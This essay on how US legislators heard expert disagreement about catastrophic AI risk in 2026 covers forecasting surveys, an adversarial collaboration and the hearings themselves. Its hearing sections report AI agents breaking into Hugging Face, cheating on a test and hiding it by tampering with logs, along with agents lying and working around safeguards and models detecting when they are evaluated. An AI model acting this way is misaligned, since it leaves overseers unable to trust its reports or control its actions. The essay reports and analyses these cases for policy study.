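If a little dissent is enough to weaken support for a law, the law's opponents can succeed by making the science look unsettled, even if they don't win the scientific argument. Cigarette makers did this for decades over smoking and cancer. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action*, describe how organised opponents of climate legislation tried to convince the public that climate scientists disagreed widely, and report that people's support for climate policy was linked to how much they thought scientists agreed. Landrum and Slater report that in 2015 the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, funded a book called *Why Scientists Disagree about Climate Change*, which science teachers across the United States received by post.

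Manufactured doubt and sincere dissent can sound identical at a hearing, but they have different purposes. A sincere dissenter thinks the majority is wrong, wants to settle the question, and can usually name a result that would change their mind. A campaign that manufactures doubt benefits as long as the question stays open, so it has no reason to propose a test and a strong incentive to raise a new objection when someone answers the last one.

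When a campaign has exaggerated the size of a small minority, the 27-country test suggests that telling people how many scientists hold each view corrects the false impression. The same remedy would mislead people about catastrophic AI risk, because experts' estimates of it really do vary widely. If an advocate claimed a consensus on that risk, the first well-qualified sceptic to testify would show that the claim was false.

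Experts are sometimes hired to take a side, as each side is tempted to assume of the other's, and a committee should ask who pays them. But interested parties can also promote dissenters who mean what they say, as American officials did in the test-ban debate. Lewis suspected the Atomic Energy Commission of prompting Austin Brues, but Brues's point about the doses was probably sound whether or not it had.

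## What do AI experts disagree about?

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe combines several smaller claims, and an expert can accept some of them and reject others. For loss of control, the argument usually has five steps:

1. AI systems soon become far more capable than today's.
2. They take over AI research, which speeds up progress further.
3. Some of the resulting systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
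4. People fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. Nothing else in society stops the damage.

Modest disagreements about the probability of each step lead to a large disagreement about the probability of all five. An expert who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 33% for all five (0.8 to the fifth power). Another who gives each step 50% arrives at about 3%. Some catastrophes need fewer steps. For example, a terrorist could design a weapon using an AI system that does exactly as it is told.

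### Fast progress and automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects the first two steps very soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

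Their main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that the developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. But METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the new forecast depends heavily on a very uncertain number.

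On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agreed in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that capabilities will keep improving quickly, and said they take automated AI research seriously. But they doubt the usual tests measure it well, because most test tasks have answers that are easy to check. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

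Both findings could be true, because AI that writes code and runs experiments under human direction could double a company's pace without being able to produce a good paper alone. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be able to produce one, so Kapoor and colleagues' plan to repeat the test with newer models should help legislators check the 2027 forecast.

### Unintended goals and human control

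Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to *align* a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. They argue that people would be in an extremely bad position if a company had a misaligned AI researcher build its own successors. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

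An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence refers to thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete a task. These examples show that AI systems already do things their developers did not want, but not that any system has a lasting goal of its own that it would pursue against human resistance. Much of the dispute is about how likely such misbehaviour is to lead to such a goal. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to treating AI as something like a separate species.

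Experts can expect fast progress in AI without expecting a catastrophe. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, debated the physicist Max Tegmark in 2025 (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball guessed that by about 2030 a system might have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and be speeding up AI research without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. He had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen, and doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that before releasing a system, developers should have to show independent experts that they can control it.

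Ball's point about release is reassuring only if the danger begins with release. Lifland and colleagues worry about what a company does with a model internally before releasing it.

### How society would adapt

Kapoor and colleagues disagree most clearly with the AI Futures Project about the last step, how quickly capable AI will transform society. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want a wide range of defences against AI risks, including alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

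Slow institutions protect against some harms better than others. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI system also delays any harm the system might do there. But a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital's computers needs nobody's approval, and a hospital that is slow to update its software is easier to attack. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience is partly an answer to this problem, but resilience takes time to build, and the two groups disagree about how much time there is.

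### What the surveys asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 272 experts. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer a survey in several rounds, see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. People who are worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part.

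The experts judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm over five years. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations continued as they were. With practical safeguards, that number fell to five. The highest estimate was for "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, at 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them.

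"Catastrophic" here included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. An expert who imagined a very expensive software failure and one who imagined mass death could therefore give the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent. They also warn that small changes in wording could move a risk above or below 10%, and that the figures summarise beliefs, not observed frequencies.

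The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys people repeatedly. The institute says the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 *superforecasters* (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and 1,400 members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026. The table compares experts' answers to some of the questions with the highest MIT figure.

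| Source | Outcome | By | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities cause catastrophic harm, as defined above | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% (median) |
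| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |

These surveys are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts put the chance that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by 2031, if it happens by 2050 at all, at one in four. That implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The MIT panel gave a higher figure for a single category of risk over about the same period, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Different recruitment and the inclusion of harm to democracy may explain some of the gap. It may also be partly because the MIT figure is a mean and the LEAP figure is a median.

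LEAP's experts also expect slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039. The experts answered in April and May 2026, so they had not seen METR's November report.

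The research organisation RAND studied what governments might do about catastrophic risk from AI, but not how likely it was. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought the most promising measures were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions.

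The panel was small, and its judgements combined whether a measure was desirable with whether it was politically feasible, so they are not expert evidence that mandatory rules would fail to reduce risk. Feasibility can also change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

### What a median hides

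Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 30% and 50%. Their median is 1% and their mean is about 16%. A witness could truthfully quote either number, but a committee that heard only that number wouldn't learn that two of the five experts put the risk at 30% or more.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Two witnesses with different best guesses may have uncertainty ranges that overlap a good deal.

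People can also give similar numbers for incompatible reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed AI companies' high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without companies hiring many more employees. A committee would learn more if it asked for the range of answers and the reasons for the highest and lowest.

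### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views design research together to find or test what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this after a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

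The follow-up project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how it worked:

1. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All the concerned participants were specialists, whom the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended.
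2. Participants read background material and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.
3. They discussed their reasons online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.
4. They proposed *cruxes*, questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.
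5. They estimated how likely each answer was, and what they would then believe about the catastrophe.
6. The researchers calculated how far each crux would be expected to change people's minds and narrow the gap between the groups.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux by imagining someone whose estimate starts at 25% and who thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). It has to be, because anyone who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

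The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The best shared crux, meaning a question whose answer would shift both groups' views, was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the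 answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

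The project had 22 hand-picked participants, so it cannot show how AI researchers in general disagree. Most of the sceptics weren't AI specialists, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of a cautious forecasting style. The participants also had no new experiment to run. Scholars in other fields have reported more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

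### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts from before 2025 mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%.

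People who made better short-term forecasts did not hold systematically different views on long-term risk. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that the specialists are also right about catastrophe, and they undermine the argument that sceptics deserve more trust on extinction because they are superforecasters.

More recent forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public expected progress to be slower than it was, experts were somewhat more accurate, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's scenario also overestimated the pace at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75%. By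 November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than the scenario had predicted.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, and finds that its technical predictions held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. This is a reason to be especially cautious about estimates of how society would respond to dangerous AI.

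### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, whereas astronomers have one for calculating an asteroid's path. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify a related problem: forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right, and short-term events that reliably indicate the long-term outcome are hard to find. Stating such an estimate to two decimal places can make a guess seem more precise than it is.

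The Planned Obsolescence essay is sympathetic to this argument, although its author is much more worried about AI. The author thinks that legislators who relaxed their demand for scientific evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good AI rules. But AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. A randomised trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed some programmers slightly. When researchers tried to test late-2025 tools, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. The author hopes scientists can still agree on enough facts about AI to justify serious technical standards in time.

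Legislators also cannot avoid judging the risk by refusing to use a number. If they reject a costly safety rule, they are treating the risk as too small to justify the cost, whether or not they say so. They often need a rough idea of whether the risk is high enough to make the rule worthwhile.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a rule would remove a tenth of the risk. The rule is worth up to $200 billion if the risk is 20%, and up to $1 billion if it is 0.1%. Two experts with these estimates differ by a factor of 200, but both should support a rule that costs $500 million. They would disagree about one that costs $50 billion. Some sceptics in the 2023 project reasoned similarly, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

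The calculation leaves out deaths, which legislators would have to weigh separately. It also depends on the assumption that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and nobody has measured how much any AI law reduces risk.

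## How have legislators heard the dispute over AI risk?

The US Senate began to hear experts on catastrophic AI risk in 2023. That July Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Judiciary Committee that AI could make large-scale biological attacks possible by 2025 or 2026. In the autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators invited executives, academics and campaigners to closed AI Insight Forums. Participants sent in statements of up to five pages beforehand. The *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. In May 2024 the senators published a policy roadmap, which the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) describes as a synthesis of the forums' findings.

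Scientists argued in writing over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, wrote in favour of it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and other academics wrote that it would damage research. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated only the largest models, regardless of how risky their use was, and he asked Li and other experts to help him find a better approach. SB 53 followed a year later. Scientists have room to argue in a letter, but they don't have to answer each other.

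In 2026 American legislators heard about the risk in very different settings.

| Date in 2026 | Convener | Format | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | House Oversight subcommittee | Roundtable | AI executives, academics, a think tank, an advocacy group |
| 29 April | Senator Bernie Sanders | Livestreamed panel | Two academics from North American universities and two from China |
| 4 June | House Homeland Security subcommittee | Hearing | Witnesses including Google and an industry body |
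| 16 September | Sanders | Closed briefing | Two scientists and an investigator |
| 30 September | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Hearing | Two model testers, a forecaster, a law professor, a cybersecurity executive |
| 5 October | New York City Council | Hearing, with two witnesses under subpoena | Three former AI company employees, and four companies |

### A question about destruction

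At the House roundtable, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might be engineering humanity's destruction. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*. He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work.

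Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored key national security concerns. That warning doesn't answer Crane's question, since someone could give it whether they put the risk of destruction at 0.1% or 30%.

Crane's wording was part of the problem, because an expert who puts the chance at 2% could truthfully either say yes to "in any way" or repeat Atkinson's answer. If Crane had asked each panellist for a probability and a date, he would have learned whether they disagreed.

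Other members asked about energy use, fake pornography, military systems that might refuse to kill, and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A roundtable suits a committee that is still deciding what to worry about, but this one covered so many subjects that the experts had little chance to pursue any one disagreement.

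### Senator Sanders's two events

Sanders's April event was a panel discussion with speakers he had invited. He writes in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that he is the ranking member of the Senate's health and labour committee. The ranking member is the senior minority member, not the chair, so he could not have called a committee hearing on his own.

The speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Sanders asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating when they put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. None of the four thought so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse at well above 20%.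 Sanders had picked the speakers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

Even so, the four did not all have the same danger in mind, and Sanders's questions tended to obscure this. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that people's misunderstanding of today's AI could lead to catastrophe even without superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. Sanders summed this up as a concern that the technology "could escape us with calamitous impacts", and asked whether that was correct. Zeng said yes, although he had described a different danger.

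Nobody on the panel had a reason to test the others' arguments either. Zeng cited work by the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing as a reason to doubt that anyone could prove an AI system completely safe. A sceptical colleague might have replied that Turing ruled out a single method for checking every possible program, and that engineers might still be able to prove something useful about a particular one.

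The event's critics focused mostly on who was speaking, not on the science. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to the speakers from China, as Semafor reported in *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet China's president, scientists from the two countries could meet too.

By September senators had a real incident to discuss. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. Sanders invited Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in, to speak at his briefing on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that the three would have an hour and that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to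 speak.

The briefing did take place. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost Greece, reports that Hinton attended and warned afterwards that perhaps a year remained to set limits. A closed briefing has advantages, because senators can admit ignorance and have no audience to perform for. But the public has no transcript to check, and OpenAI had no chance to correct or add to what senators heard about its systems.

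A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Irwin had reported on 4 September that a ban was planned (*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026), so the briefing cannot have prompted the bill, and Sanders was looking for support for a position he already held.

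### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing on 30 September. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the witnesses on a single panel, so they could have responded to one another. Hawley said he had also invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. According to OpenAI's account in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and the company had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties. OpenAI could therefore make its case to legislators in private, without rival experts there to question it.

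Chris Painter's testimony was probably the most useful for senators who doubted the danger, because it described an incident that had already happened. Painter is president of METR, which had investigated part of the incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his figures. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Painter said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

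Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project and used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. In his five-minute statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. They would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and would rely on the agents' own explanations to understand what was going on. He wanted the companies to be much more open, and he wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to, for example, 10%.

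No witness seems to have argued that the catastrophic risk was small. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, came closest to a less alarmed view, saying that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system quickly tried thousands of password combinations but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This supports the view that ordinary defences can stop some AI attacks, though Gaudette also said that many American utilities lack the staff and money for them.

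Witnesses on the same side can also disagree in ways that matter for a law. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Kokotajlo said that models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, so their behaviour in evaluations would soon provide "almost no evidence" about what they would do in new situations. If Kokotajlo is right, a law that relies on evaluations could give false assurance that a model is safe.

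Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off AI was from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months" and said there was no reliable technical solution yet. A senator could reasonably have asked both men which of their proposed safeguards would still work in two years.

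Senators spent a lot of time on China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw a similar dilemma. Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents operate unchecked. How China would respond is partly a factual question, but none of the five witnesses was testifying as a China specialist. Xue, who had described Chinese AI rules to Sanders in April, could have answered part of it. But he chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, so senators would also have needed to hear from someone independent.

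The day before the hearing, Hawley had proposed a law to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, went further and recommended strict liability when agents cause deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. The choice between the two standards matters because experts disagree about the risk. To prove recklessness, a victim would typically have to show that the company had disregarded a serious risk, and the company could call scientists who thought the risk was small. Under strict liability the company pays for the damage however careful it was, so the court can largely avoid deciding how large the risk was.

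### The New York City Council hearing

The council's hearing on 5 October concerned a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, writes that it was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Kokotajlo testified again, this time under subpoena, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily.

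Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Few experts on the larger survey panels gave estimates that high, though the questions differed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was. That answer may be honest, but it is also convenient, because a company would find it hard to defend a high estimate and might later have to explain why it had given a low one.

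The former employees were stronger witnesses on what they had seen. Coxon said that AI writes most of the companies' code, that "people do not check it that carefully anymore", and that his last job at Anthropic had amounted to automating himself. The council could check claims like these by asking for company records. Turner said that he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that the company signed before its policy staff had finished evaluating them. If true, this is evidence about how Google handles internal objections, but it does not support his one-in-three estimate, a forecast that nobody could confirm from documents.

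### What the witnesses had at stake

Company executives know the most about unreleased models and have the most to lose from a strict law, but they do testify when the subject suits them. At the House hearing of 4 June on AI and cybersecurity, the witnesses included Google's head of threat intelligence and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, presented her team at Google as defenders who disrupt attackers. That description is fair, but a committee that mostly hears companies talk about defence will learn less about the risks from the companies' own models.

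Former employees can speak more freely, though their knowledge goes out of date and they may want to justify leaving. Kokotajlo told senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. Outside testers have interests too. METR needs a company's permission to look inside it, which could make its staff reluctant to criticise the company. Hobbhahn recommended that the law require the kind of work Apollo does.

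A witness with an academic title can have other interests. Tegmark is an MIT professor who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution. A committee could ask who funds Atkinson's think tank and Beall's advocacy group.

A committee can use these interests to decide which claims it should check against another source, though none of them shows that a witness was wrong. The present rules don't require witnesses to disclose enough of them. The House's disclosure form leaves out private grants and shares, and it did not apply to either of Sanders's events. A short statement of each witness's employers, funders, shareholdings and dependence on company access would help at briefings as much as at hearings.

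However, disclosure can't show where an argument is weak. For that, the witnesses need to question each other. Suppose OpenAI had sent an engineer on 30 September. Painter said that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious goal the agents were pursuing. The engineer might have asked how he could tell such a goal from an overenthusiastic attempt to pass a hacking test. Painter could then have pointed to messages or logs, and senators would have seen what the distinction depended on. The engineer would also have had to explain why the company took days to notice the attack.

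This kind of questioning works best on past events, where both sides can consult the same records. It would be less useful for testing Coxon's estimate that humanity will probably lose control of AI, though a sceptic could at least have asked him what evidence would lower it.

### Where Congress's disagreement came from

Members of Congress disagreed about AI in autumn 2026, within parties as well as between them. President Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. But their fellow Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Hawley wanted liability. Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in proposing an "AI Kill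 Switch Act", which would let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Among Democrats, Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, while others preferred safety reviews or mandatory reports of catastrophic risks.

Companies were also divided. On 12 September Amodei urged AI companies to slow down how quickly they make their models more capable, and within hours Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, said they agreed. But the companies differed over legislation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the result would let the industry police itself. Companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the senators'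 draft before the public could read it, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

The White House preferred voluntary promises, and on 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, replied the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

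Disagreement among experts seems to explain little of why Congress had not agreed on a law. Opponents of new rules mostly talked about China and innovation, and did not cite scientists who think the risk is small. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hearings had given them few such scientists to cite. But Johnson and Trump could easily have found some, and apparently saw no need to. Kokotajlo and Coxon also faced no opposing scientist as influential as Edward Teller had been.

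Expert warnings got legislators' attention. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes alarm among members after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The Hugging Face break-in had been public since July without causing similar alarm, but the Senate's long summer recess and later disclosures about other rogue agents make it hard to separate the causes. The alarm did not lead to agreement about what to do.

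Some of the inaction has ordinary causes. When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign for the midterm elections. Several committees also share responsibility for AI, and they rarely act together.

The scientific dispute probably matters more than the speeches suggest, because some political positions depend on it. Johnson said that lawmakers should handle AI as they have handled past technologies. That is sensible if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, but reckless if Kokotajlo is right. If experts came to agree that the chance of losing control of AI was 20%, Johnson's position would be much harder to defend, though Ernst could still say that China would not pause.

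## How would a science court work, and what happened when similar panels were tried?

Scientists who contradict each other at a hearing rarely have to answer each other's questions. In a *science court*, advocates for opposing scientific claims would have to do so before a panel of scientist judges. The judges would rule only on the facts, and elected officials would then decide what to do.

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer who had helped shape the early American space programme, proposed a science court to a House subcommittee in March 1967 and then in the journal *Science*. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea's history. Kantrowitz was worried about what he called mixed decisions, which depend partly on new science and partly on moral or political choices. Governments must often make these decisions before scientists agree. They usually relied on committees of scientific advisers,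 which Kantrowitz distrusted because members often arrived with their minds made up and did not have to account for their advice in public. He wanted to separate the scientific question from the political one and the judges from the advocates, and to publish the results.

Few people noticed the idea until 1975, when Kantrowitz published a fuller version with cross-examination and a standing group of judges. By then scientists were quarrelling in public about nuclear power. Hundreds signed a newspaper advertisement against it, and hundreds signed one in favour on another day. In *The Science Court*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (1993) recalls thinking at the time that technical experts seemed no more reliable than the psychiatrists who testify for each side in a trial.

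In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. Kantrowitz called his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. A journalist called it a "science court", and the New York Times illustrated the phrase with laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Mazur thinks the name did lasting harm because it reminded people of Galileo's trial.

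### The task force's procedure

The task force published its plan in Science in August 1976. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes much of it, and Jurs describes the rest. A case would go roughly like this:

1. Officials convene the court because a decision they face depends on disputed scientific facts.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side, and the court picks an advocate for each, much as a government agency picks a contractor.
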